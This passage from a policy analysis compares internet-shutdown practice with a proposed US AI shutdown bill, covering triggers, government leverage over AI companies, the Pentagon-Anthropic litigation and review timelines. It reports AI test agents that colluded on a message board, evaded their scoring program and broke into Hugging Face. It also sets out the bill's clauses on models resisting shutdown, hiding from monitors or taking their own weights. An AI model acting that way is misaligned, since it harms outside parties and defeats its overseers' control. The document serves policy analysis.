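Rosson and Anthonio classify the shutdowns of 2025 by what was happening at the time. They link 125 of them, or 40 percent, to conflict in 14 countries, and 64 to protests and political instability in 19 countries. They link another 12 to elections and 11 to school exams, though some shutdowns fall into more than one category. They call these circumstances "triggers" in a looser sense than the legal one, because no official had to prove that any of them existed.

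Officials seldom say that they order shutdowns to suppress dissent. Outside India, they acknowledged a third of protest-related shutdowns and cited national security or public safety for those, although most of the protests were against the government or came from opposition parties. Schneier on Security's *How Governments Turn the Internet into a Weapon* (2025) describes major shutdowns that autumn in Tanzania, Cameroon, Pakistan and Nigeria. The authorities officially acknowledged or justified only one of them.

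Access Now, a campaign group, records the official reason and the "actual cause" of each shutdown separately in its dataset. The official reason might be public safety, fake news or a technical fault, while the actual cause might be a protest, a war or a wish to control information. The official reason is a matter of record, but the actual cause is Access Now's own judgement, based on news reports, official orders, traffic measurements and local partners. The Internet Society (2019) wrote that official reasons rarely match what observers conclude about the true motive, but it was relaying Access Now's view, so this is not independent confirmation.

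The timing of some shutdowns justifies suspicion of the stated reasons, though it does not prove a motive. In March 2025 Papua New Guinea's police minister used a law meant for terrorism and cybercrime to block Facebook for two days, citing misinformation and pornography. The prime minister was due in court at the time in a corruption case. Chad blocked social media for 472 days in 2018 and 2019 for "security reasons", and Taye, in *Targeted, Cut Off, and Left in the Dark*, points out that the block began as the president was pushing to stay in power until 2033. During a disputed vote count in October 2025, two operators in Cameroon blamed an outage on a problem at an undersea cable's landing station, but Rosson and Anthonio suspect tampering because service returned so quickly.

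Other official reasons seem sincere. Albania banned TikTok for a year after one teenager's killing of another raised fears about social media's influence on children. Governments that cut the internet to prevent cheating do so during school exams. Some of Myanmar's resistance forces restricted satellite internet because they feared leaks of information connected with the junta's air strikes. Critics can call these measures excessive without accusing anyone of lying about the reason.

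Many shutdowns fall somewhere between a response to a safety threat and the suppression of dissent. At protests in Delhi over the mismanagement of competitive exams, police suspended mobile internet and jammed signals as a precaution to maintain public order, according to Tech Policy Press. Any large protest carries some risk of disorder, so officials can always give this reason, which critics can hardly ever disprove.

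### Whether shutdowns make people safer

If shutdowns reliably prevented violence, officials could defend them even when they silenced critics. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended the 2019 blackout in Kashmir by asking how he could cut terrorists off from their leaders while keeping the internet open for everyone else. Researchers have tested the broader claim that cutting communications calms unrest.

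*Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (Rydzak, 2019) statistically analyses how people in India protest during internet shutdowns. Shutdowns were associated with increases in violent collective action much more than with increases in peaceful protest. Rydzak argues that a peaceful march requires communication and coordination, while a riot requires much less of either, so people who can't communicate turn to violence. Shutdowns sometimes disrupted peaceful and organised protest, but the effect was highly inconsistent. In an interview with HuffPost India (2019), he put the rise in violence at roughly four times the normal level but cautioned that its size was hard to state with certainty.

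The fourfold figure does not show how much violence shutdowns cause. *A Bayesian Analysis of Collective Action and Internet Shutdowns in India* (2020) found that riots were the main predictor of a shutdown between 2016 and 2019. If officials cut the internet where riots are already spreading, violence will be higher during shutdowns even if the shutdowns have no effect. Still, the evidence does not support the official argument. Rydzak told HuffPost India that neither the central government nor the states had published any evaluation of whether hundreds of shutdowns had worked.

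*Technology of liberation or control*, Fertig's study of Myanmar, better separates cause from effect. Six weeks after the 2021 coup, the military ordered operators to block mobile data across the country. Fertig estimated mobile coverage in every township by modelling how radio waves travel, and combined this with records of protests and violence and more than 17 million Facebook posts. Because the block was nationwide, the military had not singled out the most violent townships, but the block affected townships with good coverage more than those with little. Fertig could therefore compare how conflict changed in each group.

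Protests in Myanmar fell by about 25 percent overall. For every additional 10,000 people connected in a township, the shutdown reduced the number of protests by a further 8 to 9 percent. It had no corresponding effect on armed clashes or attacks on civilians. Later shutdowns had no significant effect on protests. By then the military was arresting people for their posts, and many had probably stopped discussing politics online. The India and Myanmar studies differ on how much shutdowns suppressed peaceful protest, but neither found that they reduced violence.

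A shutdown can also respond to real violence and still be political. *The Worrying Trend of Internet Shutdowns in India* (Miner, 2023) combined Access Now's records with election results and the locations of violent events from 2016 to 2021. The full study, *Strategic disruptions* (Miner, 2025), found that shutdowns mostly occurred in areas where the ruling party had less support, after opposition violence and before the military increased its own. Physical repression did not follow the same pattern. An official could truthfully cite the opposition violence as the reason for a shutdown. The bias was in which violence led to a shutdown, and nobody could have detected it by examining one order at a time.

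### What counts as a covered incident

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives allows an emergency order only after a "covered incident", which can be any one of the four kinds of event the bill lists.

| Kind of incident | What must have happened | Minimum harm | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down | None | Whether the instruction existed, but often not why it failed |
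| Serious harm | Conduct that a developer or operator did not intend causes death or economic damage | 10 deaths or $100 million | The deaths and much of the damage |
| Concealment | The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | None | Little without the company's records |
| Loss of control | The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | None | Little without the company's records |

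The serious harm clause is the easiest to check, because hospitals and coroners count deaths, and insurers and auditors estimate losses. But the bill does not specify whether economic damage includes indirect losses, such as a fall in share prices. Investigators would also have to show that the AI system caused the harm, which is difficult if a person acted on its bad advice. The clause probably covers misuse, since a developer does not intend its model to help a criminal.

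The interference clause covers a model that resists being turned off, but the bill does not limit it to models, so it could also cover an employee who delays a shutdown, or perhaps a company that contests one. The clause applies only to lawful instructions, which gives the company a defence, but a dispute over one instruction could still become the grounds for an emergency order.

Some facts under the concealment clause would be fairly easy to establish. For example, a backup might show that a model had deleted a log entry. An "intention" is much harder to prove, because investigators would have to infer it from the model's written reasoning or internal activity, and experts could reasonably disagree about the evidence. The clause also doesn't say how serious the concealment must be, so on a literal reading one trivial deletion would be enough to meet it.

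The loss-of-control clause is the broadest. The bill gives four examples: disobeying instructions in a context related to critical infrastructure "or another high-stakes context", changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to the model's own weights. A company's server logs could show whether the last had happened. But the word "including" introduces the list, so the clause is not limited to these examples. Any unintended goal could qualify, and it is open to interpretation whether a model that misreads a request is "pursuing a goal".

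The high threshold for serious harm therefore does little to restrain officials, because they can look for an unintended goal instead of ten deaths. Congress could require the same level of harm under all four clauses, but then the government could not act against a system that had taken its own weights until people had died. A better option would be to keep the specific examples, which describe real warning signs, and make the list exhaustive. Congress could also define "high-stakes" and exclude what a chatbot tells people about politics.

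The bill leaves the finding to the executive branch. The Secretary would make it through the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA, and would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need their agreement. The bill sets no standard of proof and requires no outside expert opinion. Companies would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it, and the Secretary could subpoena documents. Non-public information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom of information laws. This protects trade secrets and details of security flaws, but it also keeps the public from seeing the evidence it would need to check a finding of concealment or loss of control.

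### The definition applied to three cases

The June 2026 jailbreak would probably not have qualified under the bill. Amazon's researchers found it by probing Fable 5 for weaknesses, and the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Even without that exclusion, nobody had shown that the model had killed anyone or caused $100 million in damage, and it had neither resisted a shutdown nor hidden anything from its monitors. The bill also covers a model that goes against instructions in a high-stakes context, but only if the model was pursuing an unintended goal. Fable 5 was doing what its users asked, even if an official could argue that it went against Anthropic's instructions in such a context by helping with requests that its safeguards should have stopped.

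The evidence is disputed, but the government's concern in June was about attacks that might happen. The bill's emergency power applies only to incidents that have already happened, so it probably would not have authorised the same order. This limit makes the bill less open to abuse, but officials who wanted to act before an incident could still use the export law.

The break-in at Hugging Face looks much more like the event the sponsors had in mind. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' cyber abilities internally, with reduced safeguards. Perez recounts how about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another set up a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. They reached the open internet and tried to evade the program scoring them. About 700 took part in the attack that broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company noticed the break-in and ended it before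 anyone knew who was responsible. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that the attackers were its own agents.

The first public account described a single system that had strayed while pursuing its test objective. Two reports on 26 August replaced that account, one by OpenAI and the other by researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The outside researchers concluded that the agents' actions seemed aimed mainly at learning how the scoring program worked rather than at stealing the answers.

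Whether this was a covered incident depends on the testing exclusion. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents that had reached the open internet were no longer in one. But it does not define "other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that everything happened during a test, while the Secretary could reply that an attack on another company's live systems was not part of any test. The Secretary's reading better fits a law meant to protect the public, but a court would not have to accept it. The bill text from Lieu's office is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so its drafters may not have considered such a case. Congress could resolve the doubt by specifying that the exclusion stops applying as soon as a system affects anyone outside the test.

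Without the exclusion, the loss-of-control clause would fit the incident fairly well, because evading the scoring program could count as subverting a monitoring mechanism. OpenAI could still argue that it had wanted its agents to do well in the test and that only their methods were unintended. The outside researchers' finding about motive would help answer that argument, but they published it five weeks after the disclosure. The Secretary also would not have known which company to send an order to until OpenAI had traced the attack.

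An official might also stretch the same clause. Suppose that a week before an election, a popular chatbot tells people that the finance minister took bribes, citing newspaper reports that the minister denies. Nobody has died, but the company's published rules promise political neutrality, so officials claim that the chatbot is pursuing an unintended political goal and that an election is a high-stakes context. The company replies that it was only summarising the news. To prove this, it might have to disclose its instructions to the model, details of its training and a large sample of answers about other politicians. If it had already apologised and called the answers unintended, it would have conceded part of the officials' case.

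The claim is weak, and a judge might well reject it. An order would also have to be proportionate, and halting a whole model over one answer plainly is not. But the halt would only need to last until the vote to serve its purpose.

An official could use a safety trigger against a troublesome AI company without inventing a violation. Every widely used model sometimes departs from its instructions, so real examples of misconduct would accumulate, and the official could wait to act on one until the company became troublesome. In India, shutdowns likewise followed real violence but fell mostly on areas that gave the ruling party less support.

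### Reasons for restricting chatbots

Governments have already restricted AI services, mostly for reasons unrelated to loss of control. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy because of privacy concerns, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about a month. In January 2025, the authority also ordered restrictions on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek over privacy.

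Countries have restricted Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, for two different reasons. In July 2025 a court in Ankara restricted access to Grok content after it insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and prosecutors cited public order. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok because people were using it to make sexual images of real people without their consent.

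In China, several companies switched off their chatbots' ability to analyse photographs during the university entrance exam in June 2025, which stopped candidates from photographing questions to get the answers. It is unclear whether officials ordered this. If they did, the order was much narrower than the nationwide internet shutdowns during exams in Iraq and Syria, because it disabled one chatbot function and left the internet on.

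Similar reasons appear in the record of networks and platforms.

| Stated reason | AI service | Network or platform |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | TikTok in the United States, January 2025 |
| Public order | Grok in Turkey | Mobile internet at protests in Delhi |
| Sexual content | Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia | Facebook in Papua New Guinea |
| Privacy | ChatGPT and DeepSeek in Italy | Starlink in Syria |
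| Fair exams | Photo analysis by Chinese chatbots | Nationwide internet access in Iraq |

The same reason for intervening can be strong in one case and weak in another. Anyone could check whether Grok would produce a sexual image of a real person by asking it for one, and the people in the images had an obvious complaint. Italy's privacy regulator was enforcing a law within its normal duties. Syria's communications ministry also cited privacy when it confiscated Starlink equipment that connected more than 5,000 people, but it complained about losing revenue too. The Turkish case most resembles the suppression of dissent. Grok had clearly insulted the president, and the dispute was over whether an insult justified restricting what people could read.

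The TikTok case shows that a government can treat its own safety justification as negotiable. Congress passed a law that could ban the app on national security grounds, and the Supreme Court upheld it. Rosson and Anthonio report that TikTok returned after 14 hours because Donald Trump signalled that he would delay enforcement. The government then postponed it repeatedly while American companies negotiated for control of TikTok's US operations. The danger may have been real, but officials evidently tolerated it for a year while pursuing other aims.

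None of the AI restrictions in the table clearly followed a covered incident. Insults, sexual images, privacy breaches and help with cheating can all be harmful, but the bill names none of them. As written, the American trigger is therefore narrower than the reasons governments have used to restrict AI. The narrower trigger would offer no protection if officials could describe any embarrassing or offensive answer as the pursuit of an unintended goal.

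### What an investigation can establish

Supporters of the bill can fairly reply that an AI incident, unlike a predicted riot, leaves records. When a government cuts the internet to prevent a riot, nobody can check whether the riot would have happened. Outside researchers could reconstruct what the OpenAI agents had done and correct the first account. Hugging Face, the victim, had its own evidence and had noticed the attack before OpenAI traced it. An official who wanted to invent such an incident would have to fabricate records at two companies, which is far harder than announcing that a protest might turn violent.

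The reply works best when an AI system has harmed an outsider who can speak publicly. It is weaker when the only evidence is on the developer's computers, as it often would be when the trigger is concealment or an unintended goal. The developer might hide an incident to protect its business, and the government might reveal only the parts that support its order. Perez proposes giving independent evaluators an enforceable right to see the evidence required to justify a stop, so that an investigation would not depend on either side's goodwill. Without that right, an investigation like the Hugging Face one would be possible after an incident, but could not be counted on.

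Even a thorough investigation might establish only that the incident was real. It would not explain why the Secretary acted against one company and ignored a similar incident at another. Explaining that requires comparing many cases, as Miner did with Indian districts. Researchers would need to see the reported incidents that led to no order, as well as the published orders. They could then check whether companies that had criticised the administration received harsher orders for similar conduct. With so few companies, a pattern might take years to appear.

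Congress can test the definition much sooner. Researchers could take a sample of the incidents that Perez studied, remove the companies' names, and ask separate panels of engineers and lawyers which were covered incidents and under which clause. If the panels agreed about loss of control nearly as often as about deaths and damage, the objection that the loss-of-control clause is too vague would be much weaker. If they often disagreed, an official could find support for almost any decision, and Congress would have good reason to narrow the clause before giving anyone the power to act on it.

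## The threat of shutdown as leverage over AI companies

An official who could justify a shutdown order on loose grounds may be able to win concessions from a company by mentioning the possibility, without signing one. Traffic monitors and yearly counts of shutdowns would miss this abuse because nothing goes offline, and the company may prefer to keep quiet.

### When a company gives way

A company has a financial reason to give way when it expects defiance to cost more than the concession:

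p × L > C

Here p is the probability that a refusal leads to an order, L is what the company would lose under that order, and C is what it would lose by doing what the official wants.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues put Anthropic's annual recurring revenue at more than $65 billion, or about $178 million a day. If an order took products that bring in a quarter of that revenue offline for 18 days, roughly as long as Fable 5 was offline in June, Anthropic would lose about $800 million in sales. If the company put the chance of such an order at one in ten, its expected loss would be $80 million. Any demand that cost less would be worth accepting, such as softening a chatbot's answers about one minister, which would cost almost nothing.

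The quarter and the one in ten are assumptions, and lost sales are a rough measure of harm. Lost sales overstate the harm when customers move to the company's other models, as many could in June, and understate it when customers leave for good. C is even harder to estimate. It includes whatever the company's leaders and staff would find intolerable, and the risk that giving in once invites further demands.

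An official loses very little by threatening a shutdown as long as companies keep giving way. A government that has issued few shutdown orders may therefore have shown restraint, or it may have got what it wanted without them.

### The fine and the lost revenue

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would allow fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Other violations, such as failing to report an incident, could bring fines of up to $2 million a day. The $20 million fine would matter less to a larger company.

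| Annual revenue | Revenue per day | Maximum daily fine compared with daily revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million, the bill's threshold | $1.4 million | Nearly 15 times as much |
| $7.3 billion | $20 million | The same |
| $65 billion | $178 million | 11 percent |

The fine would ruin a company at the threshold within weeks, so the company would probably obey even an order its lawyers thought unlawful. For a company of Anthropic's size, obeying an order that stopped more than 11 percent of its sales would cost more than defying it, if the fine were the only penalty. But the Secretary of Homeland Security could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a company that ignored a court's order would risk being held in contempt. A large company therefore has more to fear from the halt than from the fine, so Congress would remove little of the leverage over it by lowering the fine.

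The Secretary would also have discretion over the amount of the penalty. After a hearing, the Secretary would have to weigh the company's culpability, its good faith and any other factor "that justice may require". This discretion is normal in civil penalties, but it would let an official offer leniency over a late report in exchange for help with something else.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

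The best-documented threat against an AI company concerned its customers, not a shutdown. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's executives on 24 February 2026 that they had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its models without the restrictions.

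Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The company's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, but Anthropic feared the full measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about the consequences of dealing with it.

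Anthropic refused even though the threat was plainly serious and the threatened loss was large. It said that giving up its limits would erode the purpose its founders created it for. In the inequality, C was very high, and most other demands would be easier to accept.

The government had a serious argument, set out in a memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the Pentagon in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. The Pentagon also worried that a supplier able to stop a model during a war might use that ability as leverage over how the military fought.

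Hegseth made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August, concluding that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for criticising them. She found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and that the government had backed away from its claim about a backdoor. Michael's memo linked the increased risk partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

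The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on the other designation. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the court held 2–1 on 25 September that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation. The majority relied on restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from performing government users' tasks. It also cited a dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation. Lin had examined what appear to be some of the same events and found them much less troubling. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked to resolve the problem. In another, Amodei had confirmed that the company had no objection to the operation.

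The laws also differ, in that the one Lin applied concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, while the one in the Washington case refers to "any person". According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked on 13 October for the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

The threat, the deadline and the demand are on record, but the motive is still disputed. Lin's finding carries more weight than a commentator's suspicion, but it does not bind the appeals court. The scope of the measures is a better sign of abuse than anyone's tone. The Pentagon can protect itself from an unreliable supplier by refusing to buy Claude, and forbidding a contractor to use Claude for its payroll adds nothing to that protection. Lin found that the law behind the designation gave Hegseth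 no authority to forbid such use. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban.

### Orders and requests since June

Hegseth welcomed the Commerce Department's June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, writing, according to Rozenshtein, that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. At the time, the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities. These facts make it reasonable to suspect that the order continued the earlier fight, but they are far from proving it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order, and Hegseth may have had no part in it. The government's stated reason was the disputed jailbreak.

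The administration also asked OpenAI to delay the general release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI did so, "complying under protest" in Perez's words. According to press reports, the staggered release came in late June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, and the full release around 9 July. The White House said its concern was cybersecurity.

No statute required OpenAI to wait. Perez traces the government's influence to voluntary model-testing agreements from 2024. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the administration considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea. Trump instead ordered agencies to create a framework under which developers could choose to submit a model up to 30 days before giving it to trusted partners.

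The delay weakens the claim that officials cared only about Anthropic's models. It also fits a pattern of asking first and issuing an order if the company refuses, which is how the administration describes its dealings with Anthropic. No public evidence shows that anyone threatened OpenAI. But its executives had just seen a competitor lose two products in an evening, and that alone may have made a voluntary request hard to refuse.

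In the autumn the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and helps protect American systems, made a broader request. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) relays a later Reuters report that Google had also stopped its work, in November, and that Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

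The NSA's reason was strong. The companies had told officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. VandeHei (2026) reports these details in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios article that interstice (2026) reposted on the forum LessWrong. VandeHei is less sure than Reuters that every company paused.

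On the public facts, the request was not an abuse, because it addressed the danger that prompted it. Still, VandeHei compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime", and it stayed secret for months. The NSA is also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive code-breaking work and let it see significant findings first. Early notice would help the agency warn the owners of vulnerable systems, but it could also help the agency read other people's messages before anyone fixed the flaw. Outsiders cannot tell how much each purpose matters to the NSA, and a company that depends on the agency's goodwill has little reason to ask.

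### Operators with a licence to lose

Telecom companies have faced this kind of pressure for much longer. A mobile operator has its masts, shops and staff in the country whose government licenses it, so if it refuses an order, it can lose its whole local business and endanger its employees.

During the Egyptian protests of January 2011, the authorities told mobile operators to suspend service in selected areas. Vodafone, the British company that controlled one of the largest networks, said that Egyptian law obliged it to comply and that it had no practical alternative. Days later the authorities used emergency powers to make the operators send pro-government text messages to their customers. Vodafone publicly called this unacceptable, but the messages had already gone out. The authorities had used their power over the network to make the company carry propaganda, which did nothing to address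 any danger the network posed.

The Norwegian company Telenor resisted the authorities in Myanmar in a different way. After the coup of February 2021, it published the orders it received from them until, about two weeks later, it said it could no longer do so. It wrote off the value of its Myanmar business that May and agreed in July to sell it to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company, for $105 million. Telenor later said it was leaving because of pressure to activate surveillance equipment on its network. The sale went through in March 2022.

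Telenor could leave Myanmar because it was one market among several. The phone records of its customers, who could not leave, passed to a new owner along with the network. A company that can leave a country can avoid taking part in an abuse there without protecting anyone from it.

An AI company facing a foreign government is in a position like Telenor's, and often a better one, because it may have no local equipment to abandon. When OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy, it kept serving the rest of the world. An AI company facing its home government is more like Vodafone's Egyptian subsidiary. Anthropic cannot sell its American business and operate elsewhere, because its headquarters and much of its staff and computing power are in the United States.

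### What AI companies can fall back on

The leading AI companies can afford to fight in court. Anthropic filed both of its lawsuits on 9 March and won a preliminary injunction in California 17 days later. Former judges, retired military officers and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic. Publicity helps a company recruit allies, although in Anthropic's case it also seems to have provoked officials.

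The company also has leverage because the government wants its product. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) describes the administration defending the designation while trying to work out how to adopt Mythos. Lin's ruling cites news reports that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying the model in April. An official who threatens to halt a model that other agencies rely on may meet resistance inside the government, which makes the threat less likely to be real.

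But an AI company's importance also attracts government demands. Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" at the meeting where he threatened to take it under the Defense Production Act. A government that thinks it needs a product and can't simply buy another has a reason to want control over the company that makes it.

Anthropic's narrow product range makes it vulnerable to a shutdown. Google could lose its AI revenue for a month and still sell advertising, but nearly everything Anthropic sells is a version of Claude. If one order covered every version, nearly all of Anthropic's revenue would be at risk, and an 18-day halt would cost it about $3.2 billion. Investors would notice the threat well before any such loss. According to Reuters, Anthropic says the Pentagon's designation damaged its reputation ahead of a planned stock market listing.

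Lawsuits also protect a company less than might be expected from the early injunction. In April the court in Washington refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case, describing Anthropic's likely losses as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Even a company that can afford months of litigation may decide that settling is better for its business, particularly if the official wants something small.

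### When pressure becomes unlawful

The main US precedent on informal pressure is *NRA v. Vullo*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in May 2024. Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers and banks. After a school shooting in Florida in 2018, she urged these companies to reconsider their ties with gun rights groups. The National Rifle Association alleged that she also privately told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped insuring such groups.

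The court held that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a speaker and try to persuade others to agree, but they may not threaten to use their power against a third party to punish or suppress the speech. Courts distinguish persuasion from coercion by looking at the official's wording and tone, whether the official has regulatory power, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether the message mentioned consequences. An offer of leniency can also be coercive, which is directly relevant to the discretion over fines in the AI Kill Switch Act.

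Like the pressure the NRA alleged, Hegseth's order to contractors worked through companies that did business with the target. The government argued that a dispute about contract terms involved no speech. Lin rejected this, citing *Vullo* for the point that an official can't avoid the First Amendment by targeting a critic's business relationships. The majority in Washington treated Anthropic's refusal as a business decision and found no violation. A company's protection can therefore depend on whether judges see its refusal to sell on certain terms as part of a policy argument.

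The precedent protects speech, so it helps a company much more when an official wants to censor its chatbot than when the official wants early access to its models or a cheaper contract. OpenAI would have had difficulty using it over GPT-5.6. Officials clearly had power over the company, but no threat is on record, and courts have not settled whether releasing a model is speech.

Threats are also hard to prove, since one made by phone may leave no trace, and a company that has given way rarely wants to sue. Its users may want to, but in *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, the Supreme Court ruled that people who claimed officials had pressured social media companies into removing their posts could not sue. They had not shown that the pressure caused the removals, or that it was likely to happen to them again. Even after the NRA's victory, an appeals court held in 2025 that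 Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

### Whether a clear statute would reduce the leverage

Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act could argue that officials already have this leverage, and that the lack of clear rules makes it worse. Harvard Law Review calls the June order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". A company that doesn't know the limits of a power can't tell what it can safely refuse. If a statute allowed shutdown orders only in narrow circumstances, the company's lawyers could tell it when an official had no grounds for one, and the threat would lose much of its force.

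In the earlier example, the company saw a 10 percent chance of a halt and an expected loss of $80 million. If a clear law reduced that chance to 2 percent, the expected loss would fall to $16 million, and the official could extract much less. The chance would fall only if the new law replaced the old powers. If the law instead added a separate 5 percent chance of an order and left the original 10 percent in place, the combined chance would rise to 14.5 percent and the expected loss to about $116 million. The bill has no clause making it the only route to a halt, so export controls would remain available.

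The Pentagon dispute tests how well a written law restrains a threat. Both supply-chain laws define the risk and require officials to determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Hegseth made his threat before the Pentagon had produced its risk memo. Lin found nothing in the record about which lesser measures officials had considered, and set the designation aside. The other court upheld the designation before it, which was made under a law with similar requirements. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors more uncertain. A company deciding whether to give in has to consider how broadly a court might read the definition, as well as its wording.

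The loss-of-control clause in the AI bill would leave the same uncertainty. Congress could reduce it by narrowing that clause and by barring officials from using other laws to halt a model for the same reasons. It would also have to deal with officials' requests to delay, restrict or withdraw a model, which the bill does not regulate. Congress could require officials to put each request in writing, state the danger, and send a copy to a congressional committee. The committee could keep the request secret for as long as publishing it would be dangerous, as publication probably would have been when the NSA first approached the companies.

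Roll Call reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have a bill that would make government reviews of advanced AI systems mandatory instead of relying on requests. Applying the rule to every developer would make it harder for officials to single out companies for pressure. But if a company needed approval before each release, reviewers could hold back a new model by delaying their decision, which would give the government leverage much like the threat of revoking a telecom licence.

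## Courts, time limits and rules for restarting

A threat to halt a model is much weaker if a judge can overturn the order within days, or if the order expires before it does lasting damage. Some countries have written both protections into their rules on network shutdowns. The AI Kill Switch Act only partly provides for quick court review and does not make orders expire automatically.

### The first sixty days of an order

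Suppose the Secretary of Homeland Security orders a company to stop its main model at noon on a Monday. Under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the company has until noon on Wednesday to ask the same Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary then has five days to answer. If the Secretary doesn't answer, the request is treated as refused, so the company may never learn why its arguments failed. The model stays offline throughout, because the petition does not pause the order.

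The company can also ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order. It has 60 days to file, and the bill does not require it to wait for the Secretary's answer, so it could file that Monday afternoon. But the bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling and does not specify whether the court may suspend the order in the meantime. Courts reviewing an agency's decision usually can. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the D.C. Circuit declined to grant a suspension and ruled 200 days after the company sued. The California court that acted within weeks was a trial court, and the bill does not provide for review by one.

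India has more detailed rules for cutting off a network. Its *Telecommunications (Temporary Suspension of Services) Rules, 2024* let the top home affairs official in the national government or a state government order a suspension, after considering whether any other reasonable means would work. The order must give reasons and define the area and services affected.

| Day | AI Kill Switch Act | India's 2024 rules |
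|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary issues the order | The home secretary issues the order, which the authorities must publish |
| 1 | | A review committee must have a copy. If a lower-ranking official issued the order, it lapses unless the home secretary has confirmed it |
| 2 | Last day to ask the Secretary to reconsider | |
| 5 | | The committee must have met, and may set the order aside |
| 7 | Silence counts as a refusal | |
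| 15 | | The order lapses, if it has not already |
| 60 | Last day to go to the D.C. Circuit | |
| No date set | A court's ruling, and the end of the order | A court's ruling |

Neither system guarantees an independent review by a particular day. India's review committees consist of three senior officials from the government that issued the order, although the home secretary does not sit on them. SFLC.in, an Indian digital rights group, objects in *Telecom Suspension Rules, 2024* that no judge takes part and that the committees do not publish their deliberations. Still, a second group of officials has to review the order, which the American bill does not require before a case reaches court.

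The 15-day limit came from a court case about the 2019 blackout in Kashmir. In *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India*, the Supreme Court of India (2020) noted that the earlier rules called suspensions "temporary" but set no maximum length. It held that the authorities could not suspend services indefinitely. The court did not set a maximum itself, but until lawmakers did, it required the review committee to reconsider each suspension within seven working days of the previous review. The 2024 rules set the limit, but they do not mention repeated reviews or specify whether officials may issue a new order as soon as the old one expires.

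A 15-day limit would have ended the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 27 June, three days before the Commerce Department lifted it. More usefully, it would have required Commerce to explain, on a known date, why it still needed the restriction.

### Who may go to court

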